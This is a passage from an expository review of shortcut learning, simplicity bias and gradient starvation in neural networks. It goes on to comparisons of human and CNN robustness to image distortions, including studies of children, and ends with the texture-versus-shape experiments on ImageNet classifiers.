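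They then built images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard CNNs reached 100% accuracy, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on any of them. When trained on the photographs alone, one of these CNNs could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

The networks ignored complex features even when using them would have improved accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature predict the correct label only 95% of the time and kept more complex features that always did. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on an i.i.d. test, when 100% was possible. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have fitted many of the examples where the simple feature was wrong in a way that did not generalise to new data, much like Puli and colleagues'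 classifier.

All these datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. The result for the joined images may also be less absolute than it first seemed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that use the photographs in the same task.

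### Gradient starvation

The two-number example also shows gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the gradient the network would have used to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In the example, raising the shortcut from 3*y* to 10*y* would cut the weight on the intended feature at a margin of 5 from 0.5 to about 0.05.

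They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and tend to occur in the same examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that works for very wide networks, and covers only two classes and two features.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect in a nonlinear network with 500 hidden units, which they trained to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

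Geirhos and colleagues point out a parallel in animal learning, the "blocking effect". An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a new cue predicts food equally well. In both animals and networks, the first cue already predicts the outcome, so there is little error left to learn from.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested networks on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. They added a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes. It raised the score to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

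The network with the penalty still used colour. On blank images that had only the reversed colour, both networks scored 9.4%. But the network with the penalty was less confident in its answers than the ordinary network, which was completely confident, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour in the network with the penalty.

This experiment is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted about 85% of the training labels. Relying mainly on colour is therefore the right way to maximise accuracy on such images. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned the penalty using the test images, which nobody has in advance in practice.

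### Predictivity and availability

A network might rely on a feature because it indicates the label well or because it is easy to extract, and many experiments mix the two. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate them in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They call the first property predictivity, defined as the probability that the feature's sign matches the label, and the second availability. They varied availability either by making a feature larger or by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear transformation that the network would have to undo.

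A less reliable feature can still add information, so using it is not always a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and defined shortcut bias as how much more the network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. Networks showed this bias even when the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut only 85%, if the shortcut was much larger (64 times, in one set of experiments). The bias increased with network depth.

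Linear models showed relatively little bias, whereas the linear classifier in the two-number example took nine tenths of its margin from the shortcut. The results differ because the classes overlap in Hermann and colleagues' data, so neither feature is perfect and there is one best set of weights. A linear classifier trained for long enough can reach those weights, and it can offset a feature that is 64 times too large by giving it a weight 64 times smaller. In the two-number example, both features always indicate the correct class, so every positive pair of weights classifies the training data perfectly, and the ratio of the learned weights depends on the features' sizes.

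Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified ReLU network, a nonlinear network whose units output zero for negative inputs. If *α* is the size of a feature and *μ* is the average distance of its values from zero in the direction of the correct class, the feature with the larger product *αμ* has more influence on the prediction. A feature that is right 90% of the time has *μ* = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has *μ* = 1.04, so the less reliable feature has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as large. The analysis shows the direction of the bias but little about its strength, because the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure Hermann and colleagues used. That may be why they needed much larger size ratios to study the effect in trained networks.

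In images, a feature's size corresponds to the number of pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, with one shape's colour indicating the class more reliably than the other's. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

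They tested that idea on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, yet the networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings. These results are stronger evidence that the background is more available than the networks' reliance on it alone, because "available" could otherwise just mean whatever a network uses.

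### Four sources of inductive bias

Geirhos and colleagues write that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". In their account, which solution is easiest depends on the network's architecture, training data, loss and optimiser. These four are the sources of its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others.

A convolutional architecture suits natural images so well that even an untrained network can fill in missing parts of a photograph or remove noise from it. Convolutions also make it harder for the network to use location, though padding at the edges of the image still provides information about it.

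Researchers can block a particular shortcut by changing the training data. For example, when they altered photographs so that texture no longer indicated the class, networks trained on those photographs relied less on texture. This works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the network's outputs to the loss for a ResNet-50 that classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, so being male was a strong cue for dark hair. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on its worst group, blond men. A version of the penalty with four settings to tune raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%.

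Puli and colleagues propose losses that favour equal margins on all images. These losses should help with the shortcut that is right 90% of the time, because the ordinary images have a margin of *a* + 3*b* and the exceptions have *a* − 3*b*, which are equal only if *b* = 0. They would not help in the first example, which has no exceptions.

Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images at each step. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that this method steers networks towards simple functions. They also cite evidence that a large step size favours simple patterns shared by many images, while a small one helps a network learn complex patterns and memorise. In Shah and colleagues' joined images, the digit was the simple pattern, and networks relied on it across several variants of the optimiser.

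### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory deals mostly with the order in which networks learn features. When gradient descent starts from very small weights, the loss often stays nearly flat for a long time, drops sharply as the network learns something new, then flattens again. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how the network becomes more complex with each stage. Researchers have proved this for linear networks and some shallow nonlinear ones, but not for the whole training of deeper networks.

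*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that in a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the components of the solution one by one, and a component of strength *s* takes time proportional to 1/*s*. The network therefore learns strong features first, and training may end before it learns the weak ones. Muon, a newer optimiser, builds on spectral descent, which learns all the components together. This removes this form of simplicity bias but does not necessarily protect a network from shortcuts. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can come with more reliance on spurious features.

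The analysis assumes that each step uses the whole training set. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the noise from small batches makes Muon go back to learning features one after another. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the ordinary gradient. The optimiser's bias therefore depends on the batch size as well as the update rule.

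Theorists disagree about whether batch noise makes shortcuts more or less likely. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models the parts of a network as competing strategies and concludes that training on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while small batches favour features that are always correct. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) finds that stochastic gradient descent can also favour a shortcut. In its data, the true label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is useful alone, but a third feature predicts the label imperfectly by a linear rule. This simpler feature competes with the true rule during training and eventually suppresses it.

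The two models make different assumptions, so both results can be correct. Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that batch noise doesn't always prevent networks from relying on shortcuts. They varied the batch size and other settings, and even the networks that did best on held-out data relied only on the simple feature that was right 95% of the time. A separate question is whether a suppressed feature disappears from the network or remains encoded but unused.

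### The case for simple rules

The same preference for simple rules may explain why networks generalise at all. A large network can fit a training set even when its labels are random, so a low training loss doesn't explain why networks usually do well on new images. Many researchers think training finds simple rules first, and simple rules are more likely to hold for new images of the same kind. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits this preference with helping networks avoid overfitting.

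Pezeshki and colleagues make the same point about gradient starvation. They conjecture that if the strongest features are reliable in both the training and the test images, a network that never learns the weaker ones is less likely to overfit. In their hair-colour experiment, a penalty that weakened the preference for strong features more than doubled accuracy on blond men but reduced average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

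Shortcuts aren't always the simplest features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the list of corrections the rule needs. With few training images, a short rule with many corrections can give the shortest total. With more images, the short rule needs more corrections, so a longer and more accurate rule becomes worthwhile. Extra data therefore rules out a trivial shortcut in some conditions, but in others it lets the network learn a complex, unreliable cue from the surroundings that it wouldn't have learned from a smaller dataset. The same pattern appeared in neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark.

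Simplicity bias can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that this bias can widen differences in performance between groups even when the data is balanced, because some groups are harder for the network to learn than others.

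## How people and networks cope with distorted images

Distorted photographs are well suited to comparing people and networks directly. Blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label, and an experimenter can increase the blur step by step until nobody can recognise the dog.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three CNNs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on twelve image distortions, and collected 82,880 answers from people. The networks had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the distorted images were an out-of-distribution test for them.

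### One trial in the laboratory

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, but a person who glimpses a German shepherd will usually call it a dog. Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). They did this with WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. The resulting collection, 16-class ImageNet, leaves out classes that fit none of the categories.

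Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds. The observer looks at a small square in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then at the picture for 200 milliseconds, then at a patch of random noise, the mask, for another 200. Sixteen icons then appear for 1.5 seconds, and the observer clicks on one, guessing if necessary. Psychologists call this a forced choice, and it makes people always give an answer, as a classifier does. A random guess is right 6.25% of the time.

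The network processes the same picture once and outputs 1,000 probabilities. A program adds the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get a score for "dog", does the same for the other 15 categories, and takes the category with the highest score as the network's answer. This method favours categories that contain many classes, so a network that gave all 1,000 classes the same probability would count as answering "dog".

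The short display and the mask are meant to limit the influence of feedback in the brain, because the three networks pass signals forward only. In the brain, signals pass from the eye through a series of visual areas, but feedback connections also carry signals back to earlier areas. People can recognise an object in an ordinary photograph within 200 milliseconds, which many researchers take as a sign that recognition relies mainly on the forward pass. The mask appears immediately after the picture to limit further processing. Geirhos and colleagues claim only that it reduces the influence of feedback as far as such an experiment can, so some feedback may remain.

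### How equal the conditions are

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) provides a checklist for such comparisons. Researchers should isolate the property they are studying, match the conditions for people and machines, and distinguish what a task requires from what is merely enough to solve it. They should also test whether a finding holds for other tasks and images, and avoid assuming that machines see as people do.

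In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It reached 99.95% accuracy on new images of the same kind, while people scored 88%. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, whereas people scored 91% when the black lines became white. This suggests that the network was not tracing each line to see whether it closed, as people are thought to do.

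It is hard to test people and networks under the same conditions. A network that computes its answer in one pass has no equivalent of a 200-millisecond display time, so a comparison of accuracies holds only for the display time the experimenter chose. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the task. In another experiment, Funke and colleagues found that a previously reported difference between people and machines in recognising objects disappeared when they made the conditions more equal.

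The conditions in the distortion experiments were not perfectly equal either. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had trained on the undistorted originals, which probably raised their scores on clean pictures. In the first six experiments, people saw each whole picture, 256 pixels across, while the networks processed only the central 224 pixels. Most experiments had only five or six observers, all students and one of them an author. Each observer gave more than a thousand answers per experiment, so the results are precise for those few people but show little about how much people differ.

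### Where people led and where they did not

People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and on pictures with every colour swapped for its opposite. People did slightly better when Geirhos and colleagues lowered the contrast or distorted the wave patterns, from coarse to fine, that add up to an image. One of the two wave distortions gives every picture the same mix of coarse and fine waves, and the other shifts each wave by a random amount.

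People outperformed networks by larger margins when pictures were blurred, rotated, had noise added, or were filtered to leave only fine detail. They also did clearly better on all three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which warps a picture to mimic how objects look in the corner of the eye.

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) had reported some of these experiments the year before, with exact accuracies. It tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, two of which are older or smaller than the networks in the later study.

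For the noise experiment, the researchers converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, so pixel values ran from 0.35 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. They then added a random number between −*w* and *w* to every pixel, where *w* is the noise width.

| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width at which accuracy is about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
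| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

VGG-16 was 9 points more accurate than people on images without noise, but 31 points less accurate at a noise width of 0.1. The last column shows that people tolerated 3.5 to 6 times as much noise as the networks before their accuracy fell to the same level.

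The eidolon distortion produced a similar gap. A parameter called reach controls its strength, and at a reach of 8, people scored 75.3% while the three networks averaged 38.3%. On grey pictures, the networks lost 4.8 points on average and people lost 1.9.

At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet scored between about 91% and 94%. As the contrast fell, people outperformed AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not VGG-16, which still scored 17.5% at 1% contrast, where people and the other two networks were at chance. The differences between networks were sometimes as large as the difference between networks and people, so a result for one CNN may not hold for another.

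### Answers that collapse into a few categories

The networks also failed differently from people. When people could hardly make out a picture, they still spread their answers over the 16 categories. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of the pictures "bottle", GoogLeNet labelled 86% "bottle", and VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". In the later study, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time under strong noise, and mostly "dog" or "bird" when the waves in the picture were shifted.

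Geirhos and colleagues measured this collapse with entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to category *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The entropy of the answers is 4 bits when all 16 categories are chosen equally often, as they should be when the pictures are evenly divided among them, and 0 when every answer is the same. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet it was close to 0 at noise widths of 0.6 and above, whereas for people it stayed near 4.

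The most common answer varied with the network and the distortion, so adding up the dog breeds can't explain the whole pattern, though it might contribute to some of the "dog" answers. The number of training pictures in each category can't explain the whole pattern either, because it was the same for every distortion.

At the same noise level, networks are less accurate than people, so a comparison mixes up how many errors each makes with which errors they make. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal accuracy, which meant showing people much noisier images. At about 80% correct, people and networks confused similar categories, but at 46% and 17% correct their errors were very different.

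An uncertain network should spread its probability over many classes. Geirhos and colleagues found that all three networks more or less did so under most distortions, but under added noise and eidolon distortions they became more confident again at some of the stronger levels. A user who relied on a network's confidence to detect distorted images would therefore have missed some of the most distorted ones.

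They also checked whether the collapse came only from always picking the top-scoring category. They let a ResNet-50 choose at random in proportion to its probabilities, and flattened those probabilities until its answers were as evenly spread across categories as people's. At a noise width of 0.1, its accuracy then dropped below 10%, against 75% for people, so the correct category was not simply ranked just below the top one.

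To explain the "bottle" answers, the 2017 paper suggests that a network may treat the noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. This is a reasonable guess, but neither study tests it.

### Training on the distortions themselves

The networks had been trained mostly on clear photographs, whereas people have also seen fog, snow and bad light. To test whether this difference in experience explains the gap, Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each was a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, trained from scratch on 16-class ImageNet, which has about a fifth as many pictures as the full ImageNet.

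They first trained one network for each distortion, leaving out the eidolon pictures because these took too long to generate. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, which is strong evidence that an ordinary CNN, without feedback connections, can cope with heavy distortion. The networks' answers also no longer collapsed into a few categories.

On other distortions, the specialists sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on normal colour pictures and sometimes did worse. The most striking failure involved uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which both look like grain on a photograph to a person. Uniform noise, as in the table above, shifts every pixel by a small random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random selection of pixels black or white and leaves most unchanged. A network trained on either kind performed close to the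 chance level of 6.25% on the other.

Training on mixed distortions helped only a little. Geirhos and colleagues trained nine more networks on uniform noise plus one other kind of picture, for twice as long. These networks did better, but so did one trained for the same time on uniform noise alone, so the longer training may account for most of the gain.

Finally, they trained two networks on every kind of image except one kind of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image they were trained on. On the noise left out of training, the networks scored between 11% and 14%, whereas a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

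| Training | Accuracy on the noise in question |
|---|---|
| That noise only | above 70% |
| The other kind of noise only | close to chance |
| Everything except that noise | 11–14% |
| Guessing | 6.25% |

A network trained on one kind of noise had learned a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show what the shortcut was. The network may have learned to undo that noise or to find the few features that survive it, and either strategy would fail in the same way on other kinds of noise.

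Geirhos and colleagues conclude that training on distortions cannot solve the problem, because there are endlessly many of them. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, since it comes from one architecture and a fairly small dataset. In both leave-one-out tests, the missing distortion was noise, which they considered among the hardest for networks. A network trained on all the others might have coped better with a missing blur. The results show that training on seven other kinds of image does not necessarily help with a new kind, even when one of the seven looks almost the same to a person.

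### Testing children

People can recognise objects in eidolon pictures, though hardly anyone has seen one outside a laboratory. This counts against the idea that people cope with each distortion because they have seen it before. But years of varied experience might still make them robust to distortions in general, in which case small children should be less robust than adults.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, from 17 schools in Bern, and nine adults. They turned the task into a game in which the child trained as a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. Each picture stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds instead of 200. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet, with no deadline, and the experimenter clicked on the child's choice. They collected 23,474 answers.

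One group of children and adults saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise on 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels, and another group saw pictures with eidolon distortions. The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, were less accurate than adults even on clear pictures. But as the distortion increased, they lost about the same share of their accuracy as adults did. They also did better on distorted pictures than the two networks trained on ImageNet alone. Robustness hardly increased after age nine.

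Huber and colleagues point out that measuring the share of accuracy lost can make poor observers look robust, since somebody who guessed at random would lose nothing. To argue that small children really are robust, the researchers looked at each category separately. The youngest children recognised only 36% of clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on airplanes. This suggests that they had not yet learned some of the categories, rather than that they were generally bad at recognising objects.

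The comparison between children and networks is less fair than the comparison between age groups. To spare the children frustration, Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This removed pictures that are hard for people but not those that are hard for networks.

They also checked whether children do the task the same way as adults. Error consistency measures how much two observers agree on which pictures they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The preprint of the study, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, reports an average of 0.36 between people of different age groups on noisy pictures, and 0.13 between people and networks. A third group of children saw pictures that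 combined the shape of one category with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either category, 88% matched the shape even among the youngest children, compared with 97% among adults and between 8% and 57% among the networks.

Five-year-olds are robust to grain and warping, but they don't yet see every degraded picture as adults do. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* reports that 4- and 5-year-olds were good at finding parts of objects in pictures reduced to two tones when the parts had clear outlines. When an outline was broken or hidden, many of them picked something with a similar outline in the wrong place, such as a hat-like shape that was not the hat.

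### How many images a child has seen

Even a five-year-old has spent a long time looking at things. To compare this experience with a network's training, Huber and colleagues estimated how many times people have rested their eyes on one point, which is called a fixation. By age five, a child has been awake for about 99 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations per second, which gives 254 million fixations.

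Counting each fixation as a new image would be generous, because a child often looks at the same scene for minutes. They therefore made lower estimates too. A plausible low one divides the number of fixations by 24, which means a new image roughly every nine seconds. (They describe their very lowest estimate as one image per minute, but the figure in the preprint, 4.24 million at the age of five, amounts to one every 23 seconds. One per minute would give about 1.7 million.)

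The number of images a network was trained on can also mean either the number of different images in its training set or the total it processed, including repeats. The table shows both the low and high counts.

| Observer | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 10.6 million | 254 million |
| Fourteen-year-old | 32 million | 779 million |
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million |
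| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

The contrast is clearest for SWAG, which scored 64% on moderately and heavily distorted pictures. This was close to the 66% scored by 13- to 15-year-olds, but SWAG had processed about nine images for every fixation a fourteen-year-old has made.

The other networks make the case less clear. VGG-19 and ResNeXt were 15 to 30% less robust than the youngest children, but they had also received fewer images, whether or not repeats are counted. BiT-M was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old. Its 14 million different pictures match the low estimate for a child of that age, and its 420 million with repeats are not far above the roughly 320 million fixations such a child has made. Huber and colleagues acknowledge the first match as an exception to their claim that people need less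 data. The strength of that claim depends on the network and on how images are counted.

They call the calculation rough and give several reasons. A child sees a continuous stream, not separate photographs, and chooses where to look. Toddlers also see a few objects repeatedly from many angles, while collections such as ImageNet have many objects with few views of each. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that people become robust by accumulating billions of varied images, because they don't live long enough to see that many.

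### How quickly people and networks generalise

Adults and pre-trained networks have such different histories that it is hard to say how efficiently either learns. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, tried to avoid this problem by teaching both something new. They used a program that imitates biological growth and descent to generate three families of knobbly three-dimensional objects.

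Twelve people went through six rounds of training and testing. In each round they classified the same 36 training pictures, with feedback after every answer, and then 51 new pictures without feedback. The new pictures showed either familiar objects from new angles or new members of the three families. Six networks already trained on ImageNet went through the same rounds with the same pictures.

By the last round, people were right on 75% of the new pictures. The three older CNNs reached 75% at their best, and three newer networks reached 83%. The networks also gained about as much accuracy per training picture as people did. This contradicts the common view that networks always need far more examples than people, at least when both can build on what they already know.

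The difference lay in the training pictures. People scored 79% on these, only a little more than on new ones, whereas the older networks reached 92% and the newer ones 96%. Huber and colleagues summarise this as the "generalisation lag", the average of training accuracy minus test accuracy:

Δ*G* = (1/|*E*|) Σ (training accuracy − test accuracy),

where the sum runs over the set *E* of rounds in which the observer had begun to learn and test accuracy had not yet started to fall. The lag was 0.002 for people. For networks it ranged from 0.048 for ConvNeXt to 0.256 for EfficientNet, and neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted it.

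They interpret the lag as a sign that networks first learn details of the training pictures and only later extract something general, while people form general representations from the start. The name "lag" is a little misleading, because the networks were no slower than people to classify new pictures correctly. They also memorised the training pictures, which would produce the same lag even if it did no harm. Still, the finding fits the earlier examples of networks that memorised exceptions.

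The study was also small. Huber and colleagues dropped five of the twelve people, one for starting above chance and four for showing no clear learning, but kept every network. They used one set of objects and one set of training settings. All the pictures were clean, so the experiment measures how learning carries over to new views and objects, not how well it holds up when images are distorted.

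### Why people might be robust

Evolution may partly explain why people can recognise distorted images, since millions of years of selection have shaped the visual system children are born with. Huber and colleagues found robustness in the youngest children they could test. In the preprint they argue that selection should favour animals that learn robustly from little, because animals need to recognise food and predators in snow, rain and darkness and can't collect billions of images first. But a four-year-old has already had four years of practice, so researchers would have to test infants to separate what is inborn from what is learned, and infants can't do this task.

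Geirhos and colleagues name contrast gain control as one inherited mechanism that networks could copy. Cells early in the visual system adjust their responses to the average contrast around them, so a faint object produces much the same signal as a bold one. This would help with dim or hazy pictures, but people's lead over networks was small at low contrast, so gain control alone is unlikely to explain their much larger lead on noise and blur.

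Feedback between brain areas is another candidate, because the mask may not suppress all of it. But the specialist networks beat people on noise with a single forward pass, and SWAG, also with a single pass, nearly matched teenagers on distortions it hadn't been specially trained on. Neither result therefore requires feedback, though people may still rely on it. Funke and colleagues include this distinction between necessary and sufficient mechanisms on their list. They make the same point about puzzles that involve judging whether shapes are the same or different. Earlier researchers thought feedback was probably important for these puzzles because CNNs did poorly on them, but Funke and colleagues found that it might not be needed there either.

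The quality of experience may also matter more than the amount. Children see objects move, turn and pass into shadow, and can pick them up. In the preprint, Huber and colleagues cite a network trained on both vision and touch, whose representations changed less with viewpoint than those of a network trained on vision alone. Attempts to train networks on video from infants' head-mounted cameras have had mixed results.

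Finally, people may make some of their own training data. While dreaming or imagining, the brain may recombine memories into new images and learn from those as well. Huber and colleagues mention a model that became more robust by training alternately on real and generated images, in imitation of waking and sleep. If the brain does something similar, people might depend on large amounts of data after all. An estimate based on fixations would miss the generated data because it includes only what reaches the eyes.

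## The experiments on texture and shape

People may cope well with noisy pictures because they recognise objects by shape, and noise disturbs an object's shape less than its surface. In the 2010s, many researchers thought that convolutional networks also recognised objects by shape. On this view, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers recognise the car. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "shape hypothesis". The evidence for it included visualisations in which deep layers responded to object parts, and experiments in which networks judged shapes much as people do.

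Other findings did not fit well with the idea that CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape. CNNs did poorly on sketches, which keep an object's contours but not its surface, and did well on pictures scrambled to destroy their overall shapes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed the "texture hypothesis", that textures matter more than overall shape when CNNs recognise objects. They define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or a wall of bottles, but not a single bottle. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline.

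A high score on ImageNet does not show whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture, because a cat in an ordinary photograph has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur.

### Classifying images from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well networks could classify images using only local information. They built networks that cannot relate distant parts of an image by replacing many of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters. A 3×3 filter combines each position with its neighbours, so a stack of them draws on a larger region, while a 1×1 filter uses only one position. The resulting network, called a BagNet, computes each feature from a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

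A BagNet, like many other CNNs, scores a class by averaging the evidence for it over all positions, but the evidence at each position comes from a single small patch. The score therefore doesn't depend on where the patches are or how they fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

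| Patch width | Share of the image | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9% |

With patches 17 pixels wide, a BagNet does about as well as AlexNet, which isn't limited to small patches. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the five labels to which the network gives the highest probability. The figures for 9-pixel patches and for ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested the same BagNets.

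Because the score is a simple average, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches contributed most to it. The strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, was often a patch of fingers in front of a greenish background, because the photographs typically show somebody holding the fish. The network identified book jackets mainly by the text on them, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites that also had text.

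BagNets can classify most of ImageNet from small patches, but this does not quite establish the texture hypothesis. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain small shapes, such as a flamingo's beak or an animal's eye. And an ordinary CNN, which isn't limited to patches, may use more of the image than it needs.

Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for similar behaviour in ordinary networks. They scrambled photographs with a program that preserves an image's local features but not their arrangement. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the original photographs and 79.4% on the scrambled ones, many of which people found hard to recognise. The program matches statistics of a CNN's internal activations, and it didn't work with ResNets or DenseNets, so this result may not apply to them.

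In another test, Brendel and Bethge compared several architectures by masking patches of an image one at a time, then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking separate patches together equals the sum of their individual effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which seem to depend more on how distant parts of an image relate to each other.

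### Combining one object's shape with another's texture

The simplest way to test whether a network relies on texture is to remove the texture from the images. Geirhos and colleagues turned 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds into edge drawings and black silhouettes. According to the scores in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), ten people averaged 87% on the edge drawings and 75% on the silhouettes, while a ResNet-50 scored 14% and 54%. But networks trained on photographs often fail on unfamiliar kinds of images, so they might do badly on line drawings even if they relied on shape.

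Geirhos and colleagues needed images that had a natural-looking surface but on which the two hypotheses predicted different answers. They made these by style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. It uses a CNN that has already learned to classify photographs. If *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the response of the CNN's filter *i* at position *x*, then

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *F*ᵢ(*x*) *F*ⱼ(*x*),

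summed over all positions, measures how strongly filters *i* and *j* respond in the same places. The sum doesn't record where those places are, so it captures texture and loses the layout. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its filter responses match those of a cat picture position by position, while its sums match those of a picture of elephant skin. The result is called a cue-conflict image, and Huber and colleagues later used such images in their study of children.

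For one such picture, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions. It had labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%.

The textures came from 48 pictures, three for each of the 16 categories in the distortion experiments. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the pictures showed many copies of the object side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image couldn't be due to a failure to recognise its sources. There were five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 images. The analysis of bias left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

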